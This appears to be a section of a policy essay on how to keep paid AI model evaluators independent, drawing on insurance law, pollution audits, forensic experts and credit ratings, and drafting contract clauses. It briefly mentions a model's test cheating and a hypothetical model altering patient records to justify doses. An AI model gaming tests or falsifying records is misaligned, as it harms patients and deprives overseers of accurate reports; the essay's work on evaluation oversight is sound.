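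Without such a promise, the customer has bought little more than access to a model. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the European Commission under the AI Act, and the draft procedure required the Commission to hear from them before closing a case. But Uuk warned that a developer could retaliate by worsening their access, raising their prices or ending the service. A large bank might be able to negotiate better protection, but a small company whose whole product runs on the model would struggle even to ask for it.

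An insurer that covers losses caused by AI could insist on an evaluation before selling a developer a policy, choose the evaluator, and refuse cover if the developer would not cooperate. The developer pays the insurer for protection, so the insurer does not resemble the insured under the Cumis rule. But the insurer could write a right to an evaluation into the policy, and it would have a financial reason to use that right.

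A contract with the hospital group or the insurer would protect that party, but would help the public only if the findings became public or changed the model. A developer with 1,000 large customers also could not practically let each one send its own evaluator to examine an unreleased model, so the customers would have to share an evaluator and agree on what it should test.

### Loyalty and impartiality

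Independent counsel is supposed to take the insured's side. The party host's lawyer should present the evidence that the host tripped as persuasively as possible, and should not volunteer to the insurer that the host had been furious with the guest all evening. But an evaluator should report a dangerous ability even if the report hurts the developer, its customers or anyone else.

This difference might invalidate the comparison altogether. In *Cumis*, one lawyer represented both the insurer and the insured, and the court gave the insured a lawyer of his own. The same remedy in AI could replace an evaluator who favours the developer with one who favours somebody else. A group campaigning to keep a model off the market might choose an evaluator who counts every doubtful result as evidence of danger. The wide spread in METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much room an evaluator would have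 to do this without lying.

Courts also have checks on partisanship that evaluations lack. The injured guest's lawyer can challenge the host's account, and a jury decides between them. Readers of an evaluator's published report may have neither an opposing expert nor access to the model, so loyalty to one side, though a virtue in a defence lawyer, would make the report less useful.

The Cumis rule is also meant to stop the payer's interests from interfering with the expert's job, and that purpose does not depend on loyalty. An evaluator's job requires accuracy rather than the loyalty a lawyer owes a client. An evaluator that owes its readers an honest account but needs the developer's approval to publish it can face incompatible demands, as Goebel & Monaghan did. In the Code, the European Commission defined an independent evaluator by its freedom from the developer and did not require it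 to favour anyone else. A rule can therefore protect evaluators from the payer without requiring them to take anyone's side.

The two roles also differ less when the client wants to know the truth. The host wants to win even if he did shove the guest. Someone who hires a surveyor before buying a house usually wants an accurate report, because missing a cracked foundation or reporting one that isn't there could be an expensive mistake. The hospital group is in a similar position, since false reassurance could harm its patients and a false alarm could lead it to reject a useful tool. An evaluator loyal to the group would therefore try to get the answer right.

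That would change if the hospital group wanted to escape its contract or an insurer wanted an excuse to raise its prices. Either might then prefer an alarming report to an accurate one.

The reply is convincing about payment, since a developer can fund an evaluation without controlling it. It is less convincing about the insured's right to choose a lawyer, because the insured can reasonably pick the one most likely to take his side. A customer that wants advice for its own use can likewise choose any evaluator. When regulators and the public will rely on the same report, someone with less at stake should choose the evaluator.

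## Evidence on whether paying or choosing an expert biases the findings

Under the Cumis rule, the insurer still pays the lawyer but no longer chooses who it is. An AI developer that hires an evaluator usually does both. Having someone else choose the evaluator while the developer pays would solve the problem if the bias comes from the choice, but not if it comes from the payment. Researchers have studied both influences in other professions, but have rarely managed to change one without the other.

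### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants in which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator tried a different arrangement.

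The old system had strict safeguards on paper. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports. But some auditors were evidently skipping the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000.

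The researchers sent engineers from technical colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. At plants under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for soot and other airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, where the engineers found 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

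At roughly half of the plants, selected at random, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers re-measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

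False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors still placed more readings just below the limit than the engineers did, so they were not entirely honest. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Almost all of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the average reduction, so the estimate is somewhat fragile. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

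Some audit firms were hired by some plants and assigned to others at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. Removing a few bad firms through stricter licensing would therefore not have stopped all the false reports.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. Auditors reported more pollution under the new arrangement from the beginning, and their readings rose by another 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses started. The bonuses probably helped, but the other changes had an effect without them. Tentative evidence suggests that re-measurement also mattered, since audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old system soon after engineers checked one of their clients in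 that group.

No comparable evidence separates the effect of random assignment from that of the central fund, the comparison that matters most for a Cumis-style rule. Duflo and colleagues think each would do little alone. If the fund pays but the plant still chooses, it can choose a lenient auditor. If the plant cannot choose but nobody checks the readings, the plant can bribe whichever auditor it gets, or the auditor can save money by skipping the visit.

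The plants in the new arrangement also did not pay for their audits, because the researchers had raised the money. Auditors were assigned at random, so neither the regulator nor the people living downstream chose them. The experiment is strong evidence against letting a company hire its own auditor when nobody checks the work. It does not show that an outsider with a stake in the findings would choose a better auditor, or that a developer's payment would not bias the findings if someone else chose the evaluator.

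AI evaluations would also be harder to check than the auditors' measurements. The engineers typically arrived about ten days after the auditor and measured the same chimney or drain by the same method. A second evaluator could rerun a hacking test on the same checkpoint, if the developer kept it available, and would soon discover if the first evaluator had invented its results. A rerun would help less when the evaluators honestly disagreed. Repeating METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, would not show which way of counting the model's cheating was right. A bonus for accuracy would have the same problem, because whoever awarded it would need to know which count was right.

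Random assignment also needs enough qualified candidates. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, but only a few organisations can test the most advanced AI models before release. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI evaluators who have to understand a developer's internal systems before they can find problems in them.

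The experiment did not increase the number of plants that filed an audit. About 30% of plants in each group filed nothing in a given year, although the regulator could close them for it. Some had shut down or disputed that the rule applied to them, but under the old system the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to file. Choosing auditors well does not stop a company from avoiding an audit, and most AI developers can still legally avoid one.

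### Experts who knew which side had hired them

Letting the people who rely on an evaluation choose the evaluator, instead of the developer, might only replace one bias with another. Research on expert witnesses supports this concern.

In American courts, prosecutors and defence lawyers hire psychologists to assess how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Assessments by experts on opposite sides often differ in the direction that favours whoever hired them. This could happen because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them, or because working for one side changes an expert's judgement.

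Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and two colleagues designed an experiment, published in 2013, to tell these explanations apart. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that the researchers offered 118 experienced psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on the standard risk assessments. In return, the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing the files of sexually violent offenders. Weeks later, each expert met a real lawyer and scored offenders using their files. Unknown to the experts, they all received the same four files and differed only in whether they believed they were working for the prosecution or the defence.

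*Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) reports that experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give offenders higher risk scores than experts who thought they were working for the defence, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means a typical prosecution expert would rate an offender as more dangerous than about 80% of defence experts would.

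Although the lawyers had not chosen these experts and the experts had not chosen a side, believing that they worked for one side was enough to shift their scores. Some experts showed no bias. This would be good news for the party host, but a hospital group that wants to know whether a model is safe has reason to worry even about an evaluator with no prior opinion.

The experts in the experiment had reason to think that the same side had chosen and paid them, so their bias might have come from the money, from a feeling of being on a team, or from both. The experiment did not test the Cumis arrangement, in which one side chooses the expert and the other side pays.

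A more recent experiment suggests that a mild form of the bias can appear without a financial reason. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people with some training in the subject to judge whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. They told each participant that they were working for the defence, the court, or the accessory prosecution, through which an alleged victim can take part in a German trial. The reward, a small shopping voucher or course credit, did not depend on the side.

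The three groups gave similar credibility ratings, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the allegation than those working for the accessory prosecution did. Instructing participants to compare rival explanations in a structured table did not reduce this bias. More than half of the participants were students, and none stood to lose a client, so the experiment may understate the bias among working experts. An evaluator could show a similar bias by reporting an accurate score but quoting only the most alarming, or the most reassuring, examples of a model's behaviour.

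The assessment method also affects how strong the bias is. The 2013 experiment used a checklist of psychopathic traits, which depends heavily on the expert's judgement, and a more structured tool for predicting new offences. The bias was stronger on the checklist, as Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* explains. (It gives the number of experts who reviewed the files as 108.) Even the structured tool leaves experts some discretion. Otzipka and Volbert cite research in which experts reported and interpreted its scores differently depending on which side usually hired them.

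This kind of bias can have little effect on a test of whether a model can break into a particular server once the test is running, because the model either gets in or it doesn't. It can have much more effect when an evaluator reads a model's reasoning and judges whether it shows an intention to deceive, and there may be no way to find out later who was right. The 2013 experiment had the same limitation, since it measured how far apart the two sides were without establishing the offenders' true risk.

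Letting one side choose its expert could make the bias worse. Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who practised where the death penalty was legal and asked whom they would work for in death penalty cases. Most (68%) would work for any of the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 20% would take no such cases. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would work for the prosecution but not the defence. The 9% opposed the death penalty more strongly than the psychologists who would work for anyone.

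Neal's survey shows that the psychologists' opinions affected which cases they were willing to take, so experts sort themselves before a lawyer starts looking for one. It does not show that those opinions affected their findings. AI evaluators may sort themselves too. A researcher who thinks nobody should build more powerful models might refuse to work for a developer but gladly work for a group that wants a model withdrawn. The developer would then be choosing from a more sympathetic pool, and the campaign group from a more hostile one.

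### Ratings paid for by the borrower

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to charge the investors who read the grades. Moody's began charging the borrowers instead in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the gap between those dates to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

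When investors paid S&P, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only where it had a stronger conflict of interest, because it could expect a larger fee or because the bond was of lower quality.

This is probably the best evidence that payment matters, because it compares one agency's ratings before and after a change of payer, with a rival as the benchmark. But an issuer that pays for a rating can also switch to another agency. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get the top rating for its mortgage securities from one agency would try another. So issuers gained some power of choice when they began paying. The higher ratings were also not necessarily wrong, since S&P might have been too strict when investors were paying.

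Researchers can check bond ratings for bias because borrowers eventually repay or default. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but were no less likely to default. The advantage was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings alone would suggest.

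An agency might go easy on a valued customer, or the customer might gradually learn what the agency looks for. The second could happen even with an honest evaluator that charges nothing. A developer that has worked with the same evaluator on five models will have a good idea of what it tests and could prepare the sixth model accordingly. Having someone else pay for the evaluation would not prevent this. Switching to a new evaluator might, but the new one would lack whatever the old one had learned about the developer.

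Going back to charging investors would not remove every conflict either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that participants who rated companies for a paying investor tended to favour that investor's position. An investor who owns a bond, for instance, has reason to want a high rating, while one betting against it would prefer a low one. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

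This complicates the case for letting a business customer choose the evaluator. Before the hospital group signs its contract, it has good reason to want the truth about the model. After two years of training doctors to use the system, it is more like the investor who already owns the bond, and may not welcome a report that the model is dangerous. Other readers with enough access and expertise to challenge a biased report could limit the harm, but the public rarely has either.

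AI evaluators also have nothing like a bond default rate. Thousands of companies issue bonds, and researchers can wait to see which companies default. There are only a few leading AI models at any time, and a model that causes no disaster might have been safe, well guarded or lucky.

### Accountants who depend on large clients

Financial auditing is the main counterexample. Companies pay their own auditors, yet researchers have often failed to find that auditors are more lenient with the clients that pay them most.

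Many of these studies look at going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not stay in business. Companies dislike these warnings, so an auditor afraid of losing a client has a reason not to issue one. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined whether local audit offices favoured their larger clients. Among companies that might have been in financial trouble, the larger clients were more likely to receive a warning. In a broader sample, larger clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting adjustments that give managers some freedom to improve their reported profits.

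Evidence from after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of American public companies under a new oversight body, supports the same conclusion. An earlier study had found that auditors became more cautious after the Act. *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity* (2014) extended the data to 2011 and found little association between dependence on a client's fees and going-concern opinions after 2003. It attributed the earlier rise in caution to temporary public scrutiny. AI evaluators' conduct in the months after the Hugging Face attack, when politicians and journalists are watching closely, may likewise be a poor guide to how they will behave in a few years.

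Some studies of auditors link fee dependence to weaker audits. Even the studies that did not find this link do not show that it is harmless for companies to choose and pay their auditors, because every company studied did so. Researchers could compare how an auditor treated a client paying $2 million and one paying $200,000, but not how it would have behaved if someone other than the client had hired it.

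Auditors also have protections that AI evaluators mostly lack. If a company collapses soon after a clean audit, the failure is public and investors may sue the auditor. A large accounting firm can survive losing one client, and a public company that drops its auditor is legally required to hire another. An evaluator of the most advanced models has only a handful of potential clients, and most of them can decline to be evaluated. If auditors resist pressure because of lawsuits, a broad client base and compulsory audits, the accounting results do not carry over to evaluators who lack them.

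### What is known about AI evaluators

No published study appears to have measured whether AI evaluators reach different findings depending on who pays or chooses them. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators have an incentive to be lenient when developers can shop around, but their main evidence is the history of credit ratings. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies may pay private evaluators in the hope of better rankings, and recommends that evaluators publish a statement of their financial incentives.

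Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which the evaluator becomes a company that earns fees from the developers it tests. In one version, participants followed simple rules, and in another, language models made the decisions. The simpler version led to the hypothesis that this arrangement would shift market share towards developers that invest in safety, but the language-model version did not support it. There were only two pairs of language-model runs, which is too few to establish what happens in the simulated market, let alone in the real one.

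There is better evidence that developers can benefit from choosing which results to publish. Dave and colleagues cite research showing that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' preferences, before it released Llama 4. When a developer tests many times and publishes only the best score, that score tends to be too high even if every test was run honestly.

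Suppose three honest evaluators test the same model, and their results differ only through random error. On average, the most favourable of the three results will overrate the model by about 0.85 standard deviations. With 27 evaluators, the figure would be about 2. (Meta's variants were different models, so its best score could partly reflect a real improvement.) Paying the evaluators from a neutral fund would not reduce this bias if the developer could still decide which report to publish, because the bias comes from selecting the report, not from influencing the evaluators.

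Readers often cannot tell whether this has happened. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that audit reports disclose how the auditor was selected, how it was paid, what its confidentiality agreement allows, and whether the developer might have shopped around for a favourable opinion. If enough evaluators published this information, researchers could look for a pattern like the one Jiang and colleagues found in bond ratings.

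An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give several teams the same model and computing budget, then randomly assign each team to work for the developer, a customer or a regulator. They could also randomly choose which of the three pays, which would separate the effect of payment from that of loyalty. None of the studies in other professions has done this. The researchers would not need a developer's permission if they used a model whose weights anyone can download. They would need far more qualified teams than the field now has, although graduate students might be good enough for a first attempt.

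## Writing the trigger: which reserved rights should count as a conflict

Duflo and colleagues had to send engineers to repeat auditors' pollution measurements in Gujarat before they could show that the auditors were misreporting. A similar check on an AI evaluator would often come too late for people who had already relied on its report. An evaluation agreement therefore needs a trigger that people can recognise without first proving bias.

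Under the Cumis rule, the usual trigger is a reservation of rights that passes the control test, meaning that the lawyer the insurer retained can control how the reserved coverage issue comes out. Someone drafting an evaluation agreement can apply much the same test to each power the developer keeps. If an evaluator chosen by the developer could control the outcome that the power bears on, a relying party named in the agreement would be entitled to a second evaluator, which the developer pays for but does not choose.

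### An example agreement

The hospital group described earlier pays for a model that helps doctors choose drug doses. The model's developer, an imaginary company called Tolland, has promised an outside evaluation of every major upgrade. For the next upgrade, Tolland hires an imaginary evaluator called Wren to run a five-week test. Their contract, signed two weeks before testing starts, lets Tolland approve Wren's report, remove confidential information from it, change the scope of the test, and end Wren's access with a day's notice.

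- **Day 1:** Wren receives access to the model.
- **Day 20:** Wren sends Tolland a draft finding. In 12 of 200 runs on a copy of a hospital's records system, the model altered a patient's record to justify a dose that a doctor had questioned.
- **Day 22:** Tolland disputes the elicitation. Wren's harness let the model edit records, which Tolland's product does not allow. Tolland writes that it does not expect to approve the report unless Wren repeats the tests with Tolland's own harness.
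- **Day 33:** Wren submits its report with the finding still in it, and Tolland refuses to approve it.
- **Day 35:** The five weeks end.
- **Day 42:** Tolland plans to release the upgrade.

Tolland has a point, because no doctor using the current product could run into this behaviour. But the hospital group plans to let the model edit records next year, so Wren has a point too. The trigger only has to fire early enough for somebody else to investigate who is right.

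### Applying the control test

The drafter starts by listing everything the developer could do to block, dispute, narrow or end the evaluation. Most of these powers will be in the contract, but some come from the developer's control of the model. Tolland could cut off Wren's access by cancelling a password, whatever the contract said.

Next to each power, the drafter writes down what would lead the developer to use it, and asks whether the evaluator's ordinary choices could affect that. Tolland is likely to refuse approval if the report is embarrassing, and Wren could make it less embarrassing in several ways:

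- **Scope:** leave out the records system.
- **Elicitation:** use Tolland's harness, in which the model cannot edit records.
- **Thresholds:** call a behaviour serious only if it appears in 10% of runs, instead of 5%.
- **Wording:** describe the altered records as "documentation inconsistencies".

Wren could make any of these choices without lying, and each would make Tolland more likely to approve the report. Tolland's right of approval therefore passes the control test.

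The test works a little differently here than in insurance, where a defence lawyer's choices can affect a later coverage dispute. Wren's choices affect whether Tolland has any reason to use its right, so the right can influence the report even if Tolland never uses it.

METR has openly acknowledged this kind of influence in its early 2026 pilot with four developers. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. But an evaluator has more reason to be careful when its client has the right to approve the public report, which these companies did not have.

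| Reserved right | How the evaluator could make its use less likely | Does it count as a conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving publication | Soften the wording or raise the thresholds | Yes |
| Redacting confidential information | Hardly at all for security details, but by leaving out awkward evidence if the right is broad | No for a narrow security redaction, yes for a broader one |
| Disputing the method | Choose weaker elicitation | Yes if the developer can hold up the report, no if it can only comment |
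| Changing the scope | Avoid or postpone tests that might alarm the developer | Yes if the developer can impose a change after testing starts |
| Ending access | Delay or soften bad news | Yes, unless the developer can do so only for a confirmed security breach |
| Declining to renew | Be lenient throughout | Not by itself |

**Redaction.** Suppose Wren's report includes the exact commands an outsider could use to edit hospital records. Removing them protects patients. Wren could not avoid the redaction by writing a report more favorable to Tolland, because the commands would be just as dangerous there. This resembles the insurance cases in which coverage depends on a fact the lawsuit will not decide, such as where the injured guest lives. Under a general right of approval, by contrast, the developer can reject a report because of its conclusion.

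The line between security and commercial interest is harder to draw. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive proposed letting developers redact security details and commercially sensitive information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Tolland might argue that a 6% rate of altered records is commercially sensitive because its competitors could quote it to customers.

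A redaction right should therefore count as a conflict unless the agreement limits it to listed security grounds, keeps the conclusion in the report, and lets the evaluator say whether the missing material matters. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but it allows redactions for confidentiality, which covers more than security. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

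Apollo also cannot publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The attestation requirement amounts to a right of approval over one kind of evidence, and it should count as a conflict when a finding depends on those discussions alone, because Apollo could make an attestation more likely by wording the finding gently.

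**Disputes over method.** Results depend heavily on the harness, as OpenAI acknowledges, so a developer that can dictate the harness can largely determine the result. The evaluator keeps the choice of harness if the developer may only comment on the draft or publish a reply beside the report, but not if the developer may hold up the report until the developer is satisfied.

Some changes of scope are harmless, such as replacing a corrupted checkpoint with a working copy, but others may be a response to early results. Kalkar and colleagues recommend recording which version the evaluator assessed, what it left out, and how the omissions limit its conclusion. Readers would then know that Wren had not tested the records system, but they would also need to know that Tolland had asked it to stop.

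**Ending access.** METR's pilot allowed any company to withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. If a company had left after seeing an alarming private report, the public would not have known that it had taken part. Charnock and colleagues discuss a milder exit clause, under which the developer can block the findings but the evaluator still discloses the purpose and dates of the work. They acknowledge that this clause may attract more developers but also hide the worst results. Either kind of exit right should count as a conflict. Tolland should still be able to cut off an evaluator without firing the trigger if the evaluator leaks the model and somebody else can confirm the leak.

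**Declining to renew.** A developer's power not to rehire an evaluator should not count as a conflict. Nearly every developer has this power, and it isn't tied to any particular finding, so counting it would trigger the entitlement in almost every evaluation. The *Dynamic Concepts* court similarly refused to presume that lawyers hired by insurers neglect their clients. This is still the least satisfactory verdict, because the hope of repeat business may be the strongest pressure in the table. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer would do more to reduce that pressure than any trigger could.

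### When the trigger should fire

Once the drafter knows which rights count, they have to specify which event triggers the entitlement. It could be signing a contract that contains the right, giving written notice of a plan to use it, or using it. The dates for Tolland's right of approval show how much the choice matters.

| Trigger | When it fires | Time left before release | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
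| Signing the contract | Two weeks before testing | About eight weeks | Powers outside the contract |
| Written notice | Day 22 | 20 days | Hints and phone calls |
| Actual use | Day 33 | 9 days | Reports softened in advance |

Setting the trigger at signing gives a second evaluator the most time. But the trigger then applies even when a lawyer merely copied the right from an old contract and nobody at the company means to use it. The hospital group also might not find out that the right exists, because evaluation contracts can make their own terms confidential, as OpenAI's supplier wording does.

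Notice is a better sign that the developer cares about the right. Tolland's letter on day 22 would qualify because it links approval to a change of harness. If Tolland had said much the same thing by phone, Wren would have understood, but the trigger would not have fired. Charnock and colleagues identify a similar weakness in assessments meant to start after a particular event, such as a major increase in a model's capabilities. Often only the developer can see that the event has happened, so the evaluator depends on the developer to report it.

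Actual use of a reserved right is the easiest of these events to prove, but it is the trigger that protects the hospital group least. It occurs on day 33 only because Wren did not give in. If Wren had switched to Tolland's harness and dropped the finding on day 23, Tolland would have approved the report and never used its power to refuse. The hospital group would then have received a reassuring report without getting a second evaluator.

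### Making the developer declare its rights

An insurer has a legal reason to announce its reservation of rights, because it may lose the right to deny coverage if it defends without doing so. Tolland has no such reason. The contract gives it a right of approval on day 1 that it will still have on day 33 without announcing it, and an announcement would only alert the hospital group. Outsiders cannot easily discover such rights. Adan and colleagues had to assess evaluators' independence from observable signs because the contract terms were undisclosed.

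The agreement can supply the missing reason by making undeclared rights expire:

> Before the evaluator gets access to the model, the developer must send the evaluator and the hospital group a list of every right it may use to block, change, narrow or end this evaluation, with its grounds for using each. Any right or ground missing from the list lapses for this evaluation. The developer may remove details that would help someone attack a system even if it has not listed this right.

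Listing a right that passes the control test would then activate the trigger. Tolland would have to decide which rights to list by the day before testing starts, six weeks before release. If Tolland listed its right of approval, the hospital group could have a second evaluator from the beginning. If Tolland did not list that right, it could still criticise Wren's harness on day 22 and publish its criticism, but could not stop the report on day 33.

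The clause exempts narrow security redactions because nobody can predict every dangerous detail. For example, Wren might discover on day 18 that the model had found a way into a real hospital's network. The method should not be published just because Tolland forgot to fill in a form.

Tolland could try to defeat the clause by listing every right it might want to reserve. A second evaluator costs about the same whether one listed right counts as a conflict or five do, so once Tolland has listed one of them, it has little reason to leave out the others. Having to state its grounds would narrow each right a little, but the clause mostly gives developers a choice between keeping all of these rights and giving them all up. Either choice is better for the hospital group than silence about the rights, because the group gets either a second evaluator or a report that Tolland cannot block.

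Tolland could also list nothing and then cut off Wren's access on day 23. That would breach the contract, but a lawsuit would probably not restore access before the release. The agreement should therefore also set off the trigger when Tolland actually uses a right, whether or not it had listed that right, and let Wren publish what it had found so far. The second evaluator would still need access from Tolland, and a contract can make cutting off access expensive but cannot prevent it.

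The clause does little about informal pressure. If someone at Tolland mentions next year's evaluation over lunch, no right has been declared or used. The agreement could require Tolland to send all its comments on drafts in writing, and Wren to record what it changed in response. In its pilot, METR gave companies a draft one week before publication, as notice rather than for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments. A record of such edits would help the second evaluator tell a corrected error from a softened conclusion, but it would not include informal remarks like the one at lunch.

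If Tolland is willing to delete its right of approval from the contract, nobody needs a lapse clause for it. The clause is more useful when one standard contract covers many evaluations and the developer's lawyers do not want to rewrite it each time.

A developer might also offer to give up a right after the trigger has fired. In *Swanson*, as Duane Morris describes it, an insurer waived the coverage defences that had created the conflict, and could then choose the defence lawyer again and stop paying for independent counsel. A similar rule would give Tolland a reason to drop its right of approval, but it would need a cut-off. By day 24, Tolland might already have persuaded Wren to change the harness. Tolland would then lose nothing by giving up the right, and would remove the second evaluator who might have noticed the change. The agreement should allow a waiver only before Wren has shared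 any results.

### Who can waive the entitlement

The party host can waive his right to independent counsel because the lawyer is there to protect him. It is less clear who could waive the equivalent protection for everyone relying on Wren's report.

Wren should not be able to waive the entitlement, because the entitlement does not protect Wren, and Wren might waive it to please Tolland. The hospital group can waive its own entitlement, perhaps because it trusts Wren or needs the upgrade quickly, but it cannot do so for Tolland's other customers or for patients. A regulator could give up a power the agreement granted it, but this would not cancel a customer's contract.

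Nobody can waive on behalf of the public in general. Most members of the public have no entitlement under the agreement to begin with, so Tolland does not need their signatures. This is a gap in their protection, and a waiver clause cannot fill it. The most it can do is prevent one customer's private decision from looking like everybody's consent. A sensible clause would have these terms:

- A waiver binds only the party that signs it.
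- The party signs after seeing the developer's list of rights.
- The waiver covers one evaluation.
- The evaluator's report says who waived.

The second term rules out a waiver buried in a subscription agreement, where the customer would give up the entitlement before knowing which powers the developer meant to keep. The last term matters because Tolland could offer the hospital group a discount for signing, even though the group's patients would bear much of the risk.

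Waiver is more complicated when customers share a second evaluator. If 39 of Tolland's 40 customers waive, the last one could still make Tolland pay for a second evaluation. That protects a cautious customer, but it also lets a customer with a grudge impose an unnecessary expense. The agreement could instead require Tolland to pay only if customers who account for, say, a tenth of the model's sales ask for a second evaluation. A small hospital with good reason to worry might then be unable to get one.

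### Three objections

The control test limits the trigger here much as it did in *Centex*, so a developer can comment on a draft, remove security details or expel an evaluator for a confirmed leak without triggering a conflict. This answers an objection developers could raise, that the trigger would always apply because every contract reserves some rights.

The trigger would fire almost every time under a contract as broad as OpenAI's supplier wording, which requires written approval for any publication. But a developer can avoid that by reserving narrower rights, and the terms OpenAI gave Apollo suggest that at least one developer will accept this. So the reply holds, but only because the hope of repeat business does not count as a conflict.

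Some conflicts surface only after the test is finished. On day 1, nobody knows that the model alters records, so Tolland and Wren have nothing to argue about. But they already know that Tolland can block the report and that Wren chooses the harness, which is enough to apply the control test. The *Cumis* court likewise wanted the parties to identify a conflict before it did any damage.

This answer does not cover conflicts unrelated to reserved rights. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four evaluators in its November pilots, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. A takeover bid during an evaluation would give the evaluator's owners a strong reason to please the developer, but it would not appear on any list of reserved rights. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose relevant financial, professional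 and personal conflicts. An agreement needs such a duty alongside the trigger, and the duty should last until the evaluator publishes its report.

The short time before a release is the hardest objection to answer. If the hospital group becomes entitled to a second evaluator on day 22, it has 20 days to find one, get it through Tolland's security checks, and let it learn the system and run its tests. Evaluations often take longer than planned even without a dispute. METR and Redwood Research expected to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but needed two more visits and six days in all.

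The lapse clause moves the decision to the day before testing starts, so the second evaluator can have six weeks instead of under three. It doesn't help if the evaluation was too short from the beginning. With as little time as METR had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a second evaluator might only produce another rushed report.

The agreement could delay the release until the second evaluator has finished, but developers will resist this, especially when a competitor is about to release a model. Alternatively, the second evaluator could continue after the release, with a public statement that its work is unfinished. This would be enough for the hospital group if Tolland let it keep the old version in the meantime, but it would be too late for a danger that begins at release or that began while Tolland was using the model internally. For internal use, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment,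 in which evaluators stay inside the company and do not have to start again for each release. A second evaluator could also work this way, but it would need an agreement lasting more than five weeks.

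## Arranging the payment so that it survives a dispute

Tolland may end up paying two evaluators while it disputes the findings of one of them. Unlike an insurer funding a defence, it has no duty to keep paying during the dispute unless a contract or a law creates one. If it stops paying Wren on day 23, Wren may be unable to afford to finish the test.

### What an evaluation costs

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives prices for four levels of scrutiny, which it calls AI Assurance Levels. It describes the figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

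| Level | What the auditor does | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, relying heavily on the company's own statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Spends months on one or more systems, with internal documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Works with the company for several years and can examine anything | Several million dollars a year |
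| 4 | Checks continuously for deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

Wren's five-week test, for which Tolland pays $500,000, belongs at level 1.

The payment rules become stricter at higher levels. Level 1 auditors must disclose their conflicts of interest, and level 2 auditors must also earn their income from a range of clients. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay. But in January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* judged level 3 to be very difficult at best, so this requirement applies to audits that hardly anyone could yet carry out.

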